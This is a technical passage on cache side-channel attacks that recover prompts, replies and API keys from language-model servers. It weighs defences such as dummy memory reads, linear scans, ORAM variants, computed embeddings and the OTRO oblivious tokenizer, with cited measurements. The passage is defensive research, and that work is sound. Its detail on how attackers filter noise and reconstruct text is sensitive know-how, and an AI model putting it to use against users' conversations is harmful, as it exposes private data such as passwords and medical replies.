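Here *m* is the number of cache lines in the lookup table, *v* the number of entries per line, *w* the number of lookups in each round of the cipher and *r* the number of rounds the attacker observes. For the last round, with 16 lines of 16 entries and 16 lookups, the attacker rules out 91 of the 256 candidates on average. Each random dummy read acts as another lookup and adds 1 to the exponent. Sixteen dummies reduce the number ruled out to 32, and a hundred reduce it to 0.14. The attacker needs more observations but still makes progress with each one. AES is easier to defend than an embedding table, because a hundred dummies usually touch all of its small table, while a thousand leave 99% of an embedding table untouched.

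To prevent such comparisons, the server could compute the dummies from a secret key, the token and its position in the text. The same token in the same place would then always produce the same 1,001 rows, so comparing two observations would eliminate none of them. This takes little extra computation, because processors have fast encryption instructions that can generate the numbers without lookup tables.

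The drawback is that the observer can now recognise repeated text. An attacker who can send prompts to the server could also record which rows appear for a chosen token at a chosen position, then later identify that token immediately despite the dummies. The attacks on the detokenizer and on confidential virtual machines relied on this kind of learning phase. Giving each account its own secret key would stop one tenant from learning another's patterns.

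The method also fails if the same text, such as a pasted password, appears at a different point in the next conversation. The dummies then change, and the observer can again compare the two sets. Leaving the position out of the calculation would solve this problem, but each token would then always have the same set of rows. The observer could treat these sets as the symbols of a substitution cipher and start with the most frequent.

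The size of the secret behind a defence doesn't predict how long the defence will hold. Blömer and Krummel studied a version of AES that rearranged its table in a secret, fixed order. Identifying that order takes 1,684 bits of information, yet their attack recovered the complete AES key after roughly 2,300 measurements.

Fixed groups avoid both the comparisons and the learning phase. The server could divide the vocabulary into 128 groups of 1,002 tokens and always read the whole group that contains the real token. All members of a group would leave the same trace, so the observer could learn only the group, however often the text was repeated. But knowing the group still gives the observer 7 bits of information per token, more than the attack on the detokenizer had, so groups of this size would probably not be enough.

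### What a few dummies cannot achieve

Two mathematical results explain why adding more dummies does not gradually lead to full protection. *Lower-Cost ϵ-Private Information Retrieval* (Toledo, Danezis and Goldberg, 2016) studies users who request a record from a database together with randomly chosen others. It measures privacy by how many times more likely an observation can be under one real request than under another. In a private system, this ratio has an upper limit, written *e*^ε, and a smaller ε means better privacy. With random dummies, the ratio has no limit unless the user requests every record. If a record is missing from the requests, the observer knows that the user did not want it, so the ratio is infinite.

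Patel, Persiano and Yeo (2019), in *What Storage Access Privacy is Achievable with Small Overhead?*, use a more forgiving definition, which allows the limit to fail with a probability of up to δ. They nevertheless prove that a system which keeps no hidden state and always returns the right record must read, on average, at least

(1 − δ) × *n*

of the *n* records. The proof is short. When the user wants record *j*, the system always reads it. The definition therefore allows the system to leave *j* unread with a probability of at most δ when the user wants something else. That applies to every record, so the system must read each one with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

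For 1,001 reads from a table of 128,256 rows, δ is at least 99.2%, which is effectively no guarantee. To reduce δ to 1%, the server would have to read 99% of the table. This is a worst-case result, and an observer who has ruled out 99.2% of the vocabulary still has 1,001 candidates left. But an observer who knows which words are likely can sometimes identify the right one among them.

Patel and colleagues describe two ways around their limit, but neither suits a language model well. The first is to sometimes skip the real read and return an error, so that a record's absence from the reads no longer proves it wasn't the one wanted. But a model cannot continue without the row, and if the server retries until it succeeds, its attempts together always include the real row. The second is to keep a random selection of records in a private store. When the wanted record is there, the system uses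 that copy and reads a random record from the table instead. But on an ordinary processor, hardly any memory outside the registers is hidden from an observer of the caches. Oblivious RAM builds on the private-store idea and offers complete protection, but with more overhead.

Even with these techniques, the guarantee is weak if the system reads only a fixed number of records each time. The paper shows that ε must then grow with the logarithm of *n*, so the ratio between two candidates can grow as a power of the table's size.

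Pancake, a system for encrypted databases, shows what dummies can do under favourable conditions. As *IHOP* (2021) describes it, Pancake stores extra copies of records and flips three coins for each request. For every head, it sends the next waiting real request, or a realistic substitute if none is waiting. For every tail, it sends a dummy from a distribution that favours the copies that real requests use too rarely. Overall, each copy receives the same share of requests, so an observer learns nothing from how often each one is read. Pancake needs only three reads per request to achieve this.

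But Pancake's guarantee assumes that requests are independent and follow a fixed distribution. According to *Aspire* (2026), the attack in *IHOP* succeeds against Pancake when successive requests are correlated. Words in a sentence are strongly correlated, which is why a language model can predict them.

### Memory traffic and requests from other users

For a single conversation, a thousand dummies cost surprisingly little. If each row takes up 8 KiB and memory delivers 100 GB per second, an assumed figure that scattered reads may not reach, the costs are as follows:

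| Rows read per token | Data read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90 KB | 0.001 ms |
| 1,001 | 8.2 MB | 0.08 ms |
| 128,256 (the whole table) | 1.05 GB | 10.5 ms |

A dense model of 8.5 GB that runs entirely on the CPU must read all its weights for each new token, which takes 85 ms at the same speed. A thousand dummy accesses would add 0.1% to that time, and reading the whole table would add about 12%. The overhead matters more when a GPU does the main work. If generating a token takes 5 ms, a thousand dummies would add less than 2%, but reading the whole table would triple the time unless the server can do it while the GPU is busy.

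Dummies also take up cache space, because they have to leave the same traces as real reads. The 8.2 MB read for one token would overfill the 6 MB last-level cache of the Intel i5-3470 and push out data that other programs and the model itself are about to use. This would probably cause a slowdown beyond the reading time, though only a test could show how much. The burst of reads may also evict the real row before an attacker checks it, but this protection is unreliable because a hostile host can interrupt the program mid-burst.

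On a busy server, requests from other users partly hide each user's lookups. If the server processes 64 conversations in each step, the observer sees 64 real rows, all from plausible text. But Toledo and colleagues prove that mixing real requests from several users is not private by itself. An observer who knows what the others are asking for can subtract their requests, and a hostile tenant could gain this knowledge by filling much of the batch with its own prompts. The observer could also still learn that somebody on the server had used a rare surname.

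Combining both kinds of cover helps, though slowly. Toledo and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that none of the other users' dummies includes a particular record, which would allow the observer to rule it out. With *u* users who each read 1,001 of 128,256 rows, the limit is

(127,255 ÷ 128,255)^(*u* − 1)

For 64 users this is 61%. It falls below 1% only with about 590 users in the same step.

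Long before that, dummies stop saving work. With 128 conversations in a batch and 1,000 dummies for each, the server reads about as much data as the whole table contains, and the same is true for a single prompt of 128 tokens. One pass through the table could serve every token in the batch and would reveal nothing about any of them, so large numbers of dummies make sense only for generating replies on a server with few simultaneous users.

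## What experiments show about noise as a defence

No published study appears to have measured how well deliberate dummy accesses hide the tokens that a language-model server looks up. Adiletta and Sunar, who proposed the idea, left its practicality to further research. Lee and colleagues come closest. Their tokenizer makes dummy reads in a working server, but as part of an oblivious RAM that also shuffles its tables and keeps a hidden store of recent entries, so nobody can tell from the results how well the dummy reads would work alone. *Beyond Wireless Security* (2026) proposes that a device run random matrix multiplications so that someone measuring its electromagnetic emissions cannot tell when it is running a model, but this would not hide which token the model reads.

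The evidence on dummy accesses is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from researchers who added errors to the data from their own attacks, and from noise experiments on encryption software and network traffic. Some also comes from a hardware accident that produced a very large number of false hits.

### Why the timing of a dummy matters

Gao and colleagues found that real lookups and false hits have different rhythms. They ran Phi-3.5-mini in llama.cpp and analysed the cache hits much as an engineer looks for a steady tone in a noisy recording. While the model wrote its reply, real lookups came about 100 times per second, one for each token, and produced a clear peak at that frequency. The false hits were spread almost evenly over time and produced no such peak. (The paper gives the time per token as about 10 microseconds, but 100 tokens per second means 10 milliseconds.)

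The language model that repairs the replies receives each observed token together with the time since the previous hit. If the gap is about twice the usual length, the attack has probably missed a token, and the model fills in a word that fits. If the gap is unusually short, one of the hits is probably false. Without the timing, the repaired replies were slightly less accurate than the raw tokens joined together.

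Gao and colleagues trained this model on artificial traces made from ordinary replies. They gave the tokens nearly regular times, then deleted each token with a probability *p* and, with the same probability, inserted a random token at a random time. On average, a share *p* of the hits in a trace is false. The attack remained accurate when they set *p* between 10% and 40%, and its accuracy began to decline above 50%.

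These percentages describe the training data. The victims in the tests were ordinary programs that made no dummy accesses, so the result does not show how many dummies the attack could withstand. A serious defence would also go far beyond this range. Nine dummies per token would make 90% of the hits false, and 1,000 would make 99.9% false.

An attacker can use the regular timing of tokens to filter out dummies that a server scatters over time. Suppose the server adds ten dummies per token at random moments. Gao and colleagues got the best results when the token times in their training data varied by 8% of the usual interval. If real lookups vary about as much, 95% of them fall within 16% of an interval before or after the expected moment. This window covers 32% of the time, so an attacker who ignores everything outside it discards about seven of the ten dummies. The remaining dummies still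 have to look plausible in context to mislead the attacker.

If the server reads dummy rows in the same burst as the real one, they all arrive at the expected moment, so the attacker cannot use timing to rule any out. The attacker has to judge them by how well they fit the text, and Gao and colleagues did not test their model on several candidates that arrive together. Their program might mistake such a reply for a prompt, because it identifies prompts by dense clusters of hits. But an attacker who knew about the defence could change that rule, so the confusion would not protect users for long.

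The closest test of randomly timed dummies in language-model services involved network packets rather than memory accesses. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers a conversation's topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. As a defence, the researchers added fake packets of realistic sizes at random intervals, which typically doubled or tripled the traffic. An attacker who used only packet sizes still scored 93.8% against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, where 100% means finding every conversation on the topic without a false alarm. The researchers call the protection partial, though they think it would probably make the attack less effective in practice.

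Fake packets and dummy table reads differ. The overall pattern of a reply can be enough to identify its topic, but an attacker who wants the exact words must get each token right. Dummy reads might therefore protect the wording better than these figures suggest, but still expose the topic.

### An accidental flood of false hits

Gao and colleagues also saw false hits overwhelm Flush+Reload. On Intel's Raptor Lake processors, a standard version of the attack produced an average of 5,612,394 false hits per second while checking 32,768 table rows, and almost none of its hits came from a real lookup. A hardware prefetcher caused this by reacting to the attacking program and loading nearly every line the program was about to check. The researchers then adapted the attack, and it worked well on the same processor.

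The accident is evidence that enough false hits can defeat the attack, but the number in this case was very large. At 100 tokens per second, it works out to about 56,000 false hits for every real lookup, more than one for every row in the table. A server that made 1,000 dummy accesses per token would produce only about 2% as many.

Deliberately matching the prefetcher's rate with dummy reads would also make little sense, because reading every row for every token would use less memory bandwidth and hide the real row completely. If each dummy read covers a whole 8 KiB row, 5.6 million per second would need about 46 GB per second. Reading all 32,768 rows once per token would need about 27 GB per second.

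The researchers restored the attack by changing their own program, which had triggered the prefetcher and caused the false hits. An attacker can't stop a server's dummy reads this way, so the result is weaker evidence against using them than it may seem.

### Errors added to recorded traces

Researchers often test how robust an attack is by damaging the data it has collected. *Automated Side Channel Analysis of Media Software with Manifold Learning* (2021), for example, added false hits and misses to cache traces and changed their order. Weiss and colleagues did something similar with their attack on the detokenizer, which turns each cache measurement into one of 64 symbols and then translates the series of symbols into text. They corrupted each symbol with a fixed probability, choosing at random among three kinds of error:

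| Error | What it stands for in the attack | Could a dummy lookup cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The attacker fails to notice that the server converted a token | Not directly |
| Insertion | The attacker records a conversion that did not happen | Yes, if the server makes dummy conversions at other times |
| Substitution | The attacker puts a measurement in the wrong group | Yes, if a dummy touches other cache sets during the real lookup |

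For UltraChat replies from Phi-3-mini, running in llama.cpp on the laptop, corrupting 15% of the symbols cut the success rate for the first 32 tokens from 57.5% to about 30%. At 15% corruption, a 32-token segment contains almost five errors on average and only 0.6% of segments contain none, so nearly all the remaining successes came from damaged data. About 10% of the reconstructions were still very close to the original in meaning.

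A prepared attacker might do better, because Weiss and colleagues trained their translation model only on traces without the added errors. If a server made dummy lookups all the time, the attacker could record them during the learning phase too, and train on noisy measurements for which the correct text is known. But such training does not always restore the lost accuracy. In the live test with OpenClaw, the researchers trained on measurements from the live system, and the attack still succeeded only about 30% of the time.

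A deliberate defence could also disturb far more than 15% of the measurements. If the server read one random entry of the detokenizer's table alongside each real one, the two would fall into different cache sets 63 times out of 64, so about 98% of the measurements would contain an extra signal. However, each measurement would still include the real set, so it would keep more information than a random substitution leaves. Only an experiment with a retrained model could show whether disturbing more measurements outweighs the extra information left in each one.

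Noise is less effective when each token leaves many traces, as it does in a mixture-of-experts model. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that sends each token through 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. They assumed that the attacker had observed which experts each token used, and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from this information. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in passages of 32 tokens. When they replaced some of the observed experts with random ones, accuracy fell, but the second model still recovered part of the text.

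The likely reason is redundancy. Each token produces 96 expert choices, which together carry up to an estimated 206 bits of information. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes only 18 bits, so many of the choices can be wrong while the rest still identify the token. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest dummy computation to blur the differences between experts, but leave measuring its benefits and drawbacks to future work. A single lookup in an embedding table has no comparable redundancy, so dummy lookups are more likely to work there.

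### Noise against attacks on encryption

The most direct measurements of random memory reads as a defence come from a simulated processor. In *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025) simulated a Prime+Probe attack on AES. In one experiment, another program read random addresses at five levels of intensity. In a second, the victim itself made random reads, but only during some of the attacker's observations. An attack counted as successful if it recovered the whole 16-byte key.

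| Source of the random reads | Observations of the key | Attacks that recovered the whole key |
|---|---|---|
| Another program, lowest intensity | 2,500 | 83–96% |
| Another program, highest intensity | 2,500 | 3–15% |
| The victim, highest intensity, in 70–80% of observations | 2,000 | 0.2–20% |

The ranges are confidence intervals, at 95% in the first two rows and 90% in the last. Random reads clearly helped, even when the victim made them only some of the time. But the researchers assumed an attacker who never changes method, and a real attacker could adapt to the defence.

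Because the attacks must recover a whole key, noise also looks more protective than it would be for text. If 10% of attacks recover all 16 bytes, and errors in different bytes are independent, the attacker still gets each byte right about 87% of the time, since 0.87¹⁶ is roughly 10%. An attacker can't decrypt anything using a key with two wrong bytes without correcting them, but could usually still learn the diagnosis from a medical reply with 13% of its words wrong.

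The usual objection to noise is that an attacker can average it out. *CacheShield* (2017), a paper on detecting cache attacks, lists additional reads as a simple countermeasure but warns that an attacker may still succeed with more observations. Li and colleagues measured a similar effect with another source of randomness. With a cache that always evicts the line unused for longest, the attacker needed about 4,000 observations to be 90% confident of success. When the cache chose the line to evict partly at random, the attacker could still reach that confidence but needed nearly 24,000 observations, about six times as many.

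Li and colleagues also calculated how many tests an operator needs before trusting a defence of this kind. If every test attack fails, the operator needs 58 of them to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of attacks would succeed, and 298 to be equally confident that fewer than 1% would. A handful of failed attacks on a server with dummy accesses would therefore be weak evidence that the defence works.

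### When the attacker sees the text only once

An attacker can average out noise when attacking AES because the same key is used in thousands of encryptions. By contrast, Weiss and colleagues point out that the token a language model generates keeps changing, so their attacker measures each token only once and cannot average. Noise should therefore protect a reply better than it protects an encryption key, provided the server generates the reply once and never processes it again.

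This also affects when the server should make its dummy accesses. *CacheShield* suggests starting countermeasures only after detecting an attack, which avoids slowing the program the rest of the time. That can protect a key if the attacker needs thousands of observations and the alarm comes early enough. But an attacker who needs to observe a reply only once may have read much of it before the alarm goes off, so a language-model server would have to make dummy accesses all the time.

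However, a server often processes the same text more than once. Chat programs usually send the whole conversation back to the model with every new message, so if a user sends ten messages, the server may process the first one ten times. A server that reuses earlier work can skip the embedding lookups for the old text, but it normally still runs the tokenizer on all of it. Since the old text stays in the same position, dummy accesses computed from a secret key would withstand this kind of repetition.

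An attacker can also use context to partly replace repetition, as in the attack on the detokenizer. Noise therefore protects predictable sentences least, even if they appear only once.

A random API key gives the attacker little context of this kind, so recovering it depends almost entirely on observing it more than once. Suppose a server makes 1,000 fresh, uniformly random dummy accesses per token, and the attacker can observe the whole table without errors. On average, about two of the dummies will be among the 250 tokens that Adiletta and Sunar found most often in keys. With the real token, that leaves about three plausible candidates for a typical token in the key, and a 25-token key has billions of possible combinations. If the user pastes the key a second time and the attacker compares the two observations, fewer than one false candidate will remain, on average, across the entire key.

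## Lookups that look the same for every token

A lookup hidden among random dummy accesses still reads the real row at its usual address, so an observer can use context and repetition to help pick it out. An oblivious lookup removes this weakness because the memory accesses an observer can see do not depend on the token. Goldreich and Ostrovsky, in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, call a machine oblivious if it accesses memory locations in an equivalent sequence for any two inputs with the same running time. Even an observer who could predict the text well would then learn only the number of lookups from the addresses.

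### Scanning the whole table

The simplest oblivious lookup is a linear scan, in which the program reads every row in order and keeps the one it needs. As with dummy accesses, how the program selects the real row must not reveal which one it is. The program therefore performs the copying step for every row, with a mask so that only the matching row changes the result. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) implements such a scan with vector instructions, which need no branches.

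Scanning works well for small tables. In one test with recommendation models, it was the fastest protected method for tables of up to about 3,300 rows. Language models have much larger tables. Scanning GPT-2 medium's embedding table, which is about 200 MB, added 20 milliseconds to each token of the reply.

A tokenizer's tables are smaller, but it reads them far more often. Llama 3.1's vocabulary and merge tables together have about 408,000 entries. At 16 bytes per entry, the tables take up 6.5 MB, which a program could scan in about 0.6 milliseconds at the same speed. But the tokenizer makes almost 18 lookups per word, so scanning both tables for every lookup would take around 45 seconds for a 4,000-word prompt.

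### Tree-based ORAM

Oblivious RAM reads much less data than a scan because it moves entries around, so that no address stays linked to a token. *Revisiting Square-Root ORAM* (Zahur, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual security requirement that an observer must be unable to distinguish the memory accesses produced by any two lookup sequences of the same length.

A tree-based ORAM arranges the table as a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for a few entries, and dummy entries fill the unused places. The program assigns every real entry to a random leaf at the bottom of the tree. The entry can then be in any bucket on the path from the root to that leaf, or in a small buffer called the stash. In Path ORAM, a standard design, a lookup works like this:

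1. The program finds the entry's leaf in a position map.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to that leaf into the stash and takes the entry it wants.
3. It assigns the entry to a new random leaf and updates the position map.
4. It writes the path back, putting each entry from the stash as deep as that entry's own leaf allows and filling the gaps with dummies.

An observer sees the program read and rewrite one random path. If the program looks up the same entry again, it follows a new path unrelated to the first.

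A table with 128,256 rows needs about 17 levels, so with four places per bucket, a path contains about 70 entries. Circuit ORAM, a variant, reads two more paths per lookup to put entries back, for a total of about 200 entries. A thousand random dummy reads would access several times as many rows and protect the token much less.

Circuit ORAM is still better suited to software because it needs a smaller stash. The program has to scan the whole stash to hide which entry it takes, and the stash holds 10 entries in the version Umar and colleagues used, compared with 150 in Path ORAM.

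The position map needs protection too. If the program read the leaf number from an ordinary array, the address of that read would reveal the token. It therefore keeps the map in a second, smaller ORAM, whose own map may need a third, and so on until the last map is small enough to scan. These extra lookups add memory accesses. *Palermo* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports that Path ORAM turns one access into 576 on average when it protects 16 GB of memory. A variant called Ring ORAM needs 470, partly because it reads only one entry from each bucket on the path, taking the requested entry from the bucket that holds it and an unused dummy from each of the others.

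Ye and colleagues also designed a hardware controller that makes Ring ORAM 2.8 times faster on average in simulations. The controller sits between the last-level cache and main memory, so it would hide addresses from someone who monitors the memory chips, but a neighbour who probes the processor's caches could still see the program's lookups. Today's confidential-computing processors do not include an ORAM controller, so the protection has to come from software.

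### Square-root ORAM with a table of 16 entries

Square-root ORAM uses a shuffled list instead of a tree. To protect a table of 16 entries, the program adds four dummies, four being the square root of 16, and shuffles all 20 into a secret order. It also sets aside a stash for four entries. For each lookup, the program does the following:

1. It scans the whole stash for the entry.
2. If the entry is not in the stash, the program reads the entry's slot in the shuffled list. If the entry is there, the program reads the slot of the next unused dummy.
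3. It adds whatever it has read from the list to the stash.

After four lookups, the program empties the stash and shuffles everything into a new order. Suppose it looks up entries 7, 3, 7 and 12:

| Entry wanted | Already in the stash? | What the program reads from the list | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | No | Entry 7 | Slot 14 |
| 3 | No | Entry 3 | Slot 2 |
| 7 | Yes | The first dummy | Slot 9 |
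| 12 | No | Entry 12 | Slot 17 |

The observer sees four different slots. All 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 possible sequences of four different slots are equally likely, whatever the program looks up. If the program looked up entry 7 four times in a row, it would read entry 7 once and then three dummies, again from four different slots. Without the dummies, it would have to read slot 14 again or read nothing, and either would reveal the repetition.

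The shuffling must not reveal the new order either. The program therefore sorts the entries by secret random keys, using a method that compares the same pairs of positions whatever they contain. For 20 slots, padded to 32, bitonic sorting, a common method, makes 240 comparisons. Scanning the original table four times would read only 64 entries, so ORAM isn't worth using for a table this small. With large tables, a lookup takes much less work than a scan, but the shuffling is still slow, and further lookups must wait until it finishes.

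### Why dummies inside an ORAM give a guarantee

With dummies alone, an observer can rank the candidate tokens by how well they fit the text. In an ORAM, the observer can't list the candidates, because any slot or path could belong to any token. The program chooses each entry's position at random and moves the entry before reading it from the list or tree again. Its dummies don't need to be plausible words, since the observer can't see which entry a slot contains. They only need to make a repeated lookup look like a new one, or a partly empty bucket look like a full one.

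Patel and colleagues' result that a private lookup must read nearly the whole table applies to systems without hidden state. ORAM can read so few rows because it has hidden state, which consists of its stash and the secret positions of its entries. Both can be stored in ordinary memory, because a cache attack reveals which addresses a program uses but not what they contain, and the program's accesses to the stash and positions don't depend on the token.

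The guarantee also distinguishes ORAM from occasional shuffling, which lets an attacker learn the new layout after each shuffle. A square-root ORAM reshuffles before it reads any slot twice, so the attacker has no stable layout to learn.

### What protecting the embedding table costs

Umar and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 medium, a small model with 355 million parameters. They ran it on 16 threads of an Intel server processor, inside SGX, which shields a single program's memory from the operating system. Each request had a 256-token prompt and a 128-token reply. The last two columns show the extra time for the whole exchange, calculated from their measurements.

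| Method | Processing the prompt | Each token of the reply | Extra time, one request | Extra time, 12 requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms | – | – |
| Linear scan | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms | 59% | 42% |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 ms | 51.5 ms | 101% | 316% |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms | 5% | 11% |
| Computed embeddings | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms | 5% | 2% |

In the reported tests, ORAM made the embedding lookup about 200 times slower for a 256-token prompt. But an ordinary lookup takes so little time that the whole prompt took only 37% longer to process with Circuit ORAM. The complete exchange slowed down even less, because most of the time went into generating the reply.

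Computed embeddings do away with the lookup. A small neural network calculates the row from the token's number, using a technique called Deep Hash Embedding. It first puts the token number *x* through 2,048 simple functions of the form

*y* = ((*ax* + *b*) mod *p*) mod *m*

where *a* and *b* differ from one function to the next. It then scales the results to lie between −1 and 1 and passes them through four layers of matrix multiplication, which produce the embedding. Every token goes through the same steps and uses all the same weights, so the addresses reveal nothing.

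Engineers normally avoid this technique because computing a row takes much longer than fetching one, but it is an attractive replacement for a protected lookup. The network has about 14.7 million weights, 4% as many as GPT-2 medium, which fits the measured overhead of 2% to 5%. It takes up 56 MB, compared with 514 MB for an ORAM version of the table.

However, computed embeddings change the model. Umar and colleagues had to fine-tune all of GPT-2 medium, because adjusting only the new embedding network did not give good results. The resulting model was slightly worse at predicting text than one that had the same fine-tuning but kept its table, with a perplexity of 15.0 compared with 14.6 (lower is better). An operator who serves somebody else's model may be unable or unwilling to retrain it, and one who did would have to check that it still behaved as intended.

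For a single request, retraining the model to use computed embeddings would gain almost nothing over Circuit ORAM, which leaves the model unchanged. Computed embeddings are clearly better only when many requests arrive together. The network can compute many embeddings at once, whereas an ORAM must handle lookups one after another because each lookup changes its data structure.

Neither result is a good guide to the overhead for a large model on a GPU. Circuit ORAM added between about 0.3 and 1.4 milliseconds per token, depending on the test. That is at most 4% of the 37 milliseconds GPT-2 takes per token on a CPU, but 1.4 milliseconds would be 28% of a five-millisecond step on a fast GPU. On a CPU, the relative overhead should shrink as models grow, because the work done in the layers grows much faster than the work of finding one row.

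The linear scan could probably be faster too. The program scanned the table separately for every token, and the timings suggest that each scan ran on a single thread. Writing the lookup as a full matrix multiplication would take about 51 million multiplications per token for GPT-2 medium, roughly 14% of the model's other work, and processors multiply matrices very efficiently. The researchers did not test this version, which might compete with Circuit ORAM for long prompts and would not require retraining.

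### Two verdicts on an oblivious tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues, who recovered prompts from the tokenizer in a confidential virtual machine, also tested a defence. They put Llama 3.2's table of token numbers into an oblivious map, an ORAM that finds entries by their text instead of by a number. Such a map needs fixed-size keys. The longest token in the vocabulary is 128 bytes, and limiting keys to 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 tokens, which made up 0.0018% of a text of more than 100 million tokens. With 8-byte keys, the excluded tokens made up 10% of the text.

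On a desktop processor, the map took 53 to 369 times as long as an ordinary C++ hash map, depending on the key size. The researchers still consider the overhead acceptable, because the time per token stayed in the microsecond range and the model's own computation takes far longer for short prompts.

Lee and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence that the defence is impractical, and attribute that conclusion to the earlier researchers, who had concluded the opposite. But Lee and colleagues' own measurements support the conclusion that it is impractical for long prompts. They built a tuned tree-based ORAM into Hugging Face's tokenizer and ran it in a confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The tokenizer became 19.3 times slower. The time to first token, or how long a user waits for the reply to begin, was 3.1 times as long on average and 5.1 times as long in the worst case.

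The two sets of measurements are consistent. Hornetz and colleagues timed the map by itself and had short prompts in mind, while Lee and colleagues timed a complete server with prompts of 2,000 to 100,000 words. For a 4,000-word prompt, Llama 3.1 normally produces its first token after 241 milliseconds, about 10% of which (24 milliseconds) is tokenizing. If tokenizing takes 19.3 times as long, it rises to about 465 milliseconds and the total wait to about 680. A prompt of this length requires around 70,800 lookups, so each one still takes only 6.6 microseconds. At that rate, the lookups for a ten-word question would add about a millisecond, which nobody would notice.

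Tree-based ORAM also limits a busy server because each lookup changes the tree, so requests have to wait for one another. When Lee and colleagues put the oblivious map into a server and sent it 4,000-word prompts, it completed about 0.85 requests per second, however many they sent. An unprotected server completed 4.45. The overhead is therefore acceptable for short questions from a few users, but not for a service that handles many long documents.

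Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would hide its lookups from the host, which cannot observe the memory of a GPU in confidential mode. But when the same researchers tested this, tokenizing became 631.7 times slower. GPUs are fast when thousands of threads perform the same operation together, but a tokenizer keeps branching depending on the text.

### How OTRO keeps shuffling out of the way

Lee and colleagues based their system, OTRO, on square-root ORAM. Without reshuffling, this type of ORAM made the tokenizer only 3.6 times slower and added 18% to the time to first token, but reshuffling raised the tokenizer's slowdown to 114.1 times. OTRO keeps the fast lookups and does the reshuffling in the background.

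A server never changes its tokenizer's tables while it is running, so OTRO can keep several copies, or replicas, each in its own secret order. It uses one replica for a fixed number of lookups, then switches to the next while it reshuffles the first. All replicas contain the same data, so the server does not have to copy changes between them. The switch depends only on the number of lookups, so it reveals nothing about the words.

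OTRO also reshuffles less often than a standard square-root ORAM. For Llama 3.1, the usual stash would have room for 639 lookups, but OTRO's has room for 16,000, so each replica lasts 25 times as long. Scanning the larger stash takes only about two microseconds.

OTRO finds an entry by computing its slot with a secret function that runs entirely in the processor's registers, so it needs no position map. It also combines the vocabulary and merge tables into one, so an observer cannot see which of the two the tokenizer is using.

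Finally, OTRO overlaps tokenization with the GPU's work. An ordinary server tokenizes the whole prompt before the GPU starts, but OTRO splits the prompt into chunks, which are 1,024 words long for Llama 3.1. While the GPU processes one chunk, the CPU tokenizes the next and reshuffles any retired replicas. Those replicas can then be used again before the prompt ends, so 29 are enough for Llama 3.1. Without the overlap, the longest prompts would need 111.

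The system keeps up only if it can reshuffle replicas as fast as the GPU uses them up. The GPU can process about 25,000 Llama tokens per second, and each token requires 15.5 lookups. Each replica provides 16,000 lookups, so the GPU uses up 24.2 replicas per second. The test machine could reshuffle 28 per second.

### How close OTRO comes to an unprotected server

With the protection, the first token for a 100,000-word prompt arrived 2.4% sooner than on an unprotected server for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 4.1% sooner for Gemma 3 12B. For a 2,000-word prompt, the first token took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long for these models, although the wait was still only about 260 milliseconds.

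An oblivious tokenizer does not make a server faster. The unprotected server tokenized the whole prompt before the GPU started, so it lacked the overlap that helped OTRO. The researchers also switched off the tokenizer's cache of recently seen words in every test, because its hits and misses depend on the text. An unprotected server with both the overlap and the cache would have been somewhat faster, but the difference can't be large, since tokenizing takes only about 4% of the time to first token for prompts of 100,000 words.

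In a test with many simultaneous requests to Llama 3.1, OTRO's throughput stayed within 2% of the unprotected server's. Under light load, OTRO raised the 99th-percentile time to first token by 27.7%, or about half a second, for 4,000-word prompts and by 13.0% for 16,000-word prompts. Near full load, the increase was only 3.3% to 4.4%, because requests spent most of their time waiting for the GPU. The claim that OTRO matches an unprotected server therefore holds for very long prompts and nearly holds for busy servers, but not for shorter prompts on a quiet server.

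Gemma 3 4B is the main exception. Even with prompts of more than 16,000 words, its first token took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as without protection. The model is small, so the GPU processes prompts quickly, but the model's vocabulary is twice as large as Llama's, which slows reshuffling. At full speed, the model would use up 48.1 replicas per second, while the machine could reshuffle only 13.6.

Gemma 3 12B may also be a borderline case. Lee and colleagues write that it meets their condition for keeping up, but by their own figures it uses 16.6 replicas per second at full speed, while the machine reshuffles 13.6. The 40 replicas in the test would cover this shortfall for about 13 seconds, longer than the model needed for any single prompt. A continuous stream of requests might exhaust them, but the researchers ran their load test only with Llama.

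The replicas use 1.2 to 2.4 GB of main memory, depending on the model, and up to 2.9 GB during reshuffling. This is modest for a server with an H100. Processor cores may be a tighter limit, because the design assumes at least as many reshuffling threads as replicas. The test machine had 64 virtual processors, and a server with few spare cores probably could not reproduce these results.

Protecting the detokenizer is much easier. A model generates one token every few tens of milliseconds, which leaves enough time for a single oblivious lookup. OTRO uses Circuit ORAM for this step and pads every entry to the length of the longest token, so the size of a read doesn't reveal the token's length. The time between tokens stayed within 1% of the unprotected server's, and the ORAM used only 50 to 68 MB.

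An ordinary shared server could use the same method against the L1 cache attack on the detokenizer. Scanning the whole table instead would take simpler code. With 256 bytes per entry, Llama 3's table would take up 33 MB, and at the speed of the GPT-2 scan, reading it would take about three milliseconds per token. The GPU could work on the next token during the scan, because the model needs only the previous token's number, not its text. Nobody has published a test of this scan.

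### What an observer can still see

An oblivious lookup hides which entry a program reads, but an observer can still count the lookups. In a tokenizer, the count depends mainly on the length of the prompt and slightly on its wording. Lee and colleagues measured how much the count reveals to an observer who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 from a public collection. Knowing the prompt's length in bytes narrows the candidates to about 46 on average, and also knowing the exact number of lookups narrows them to about three.

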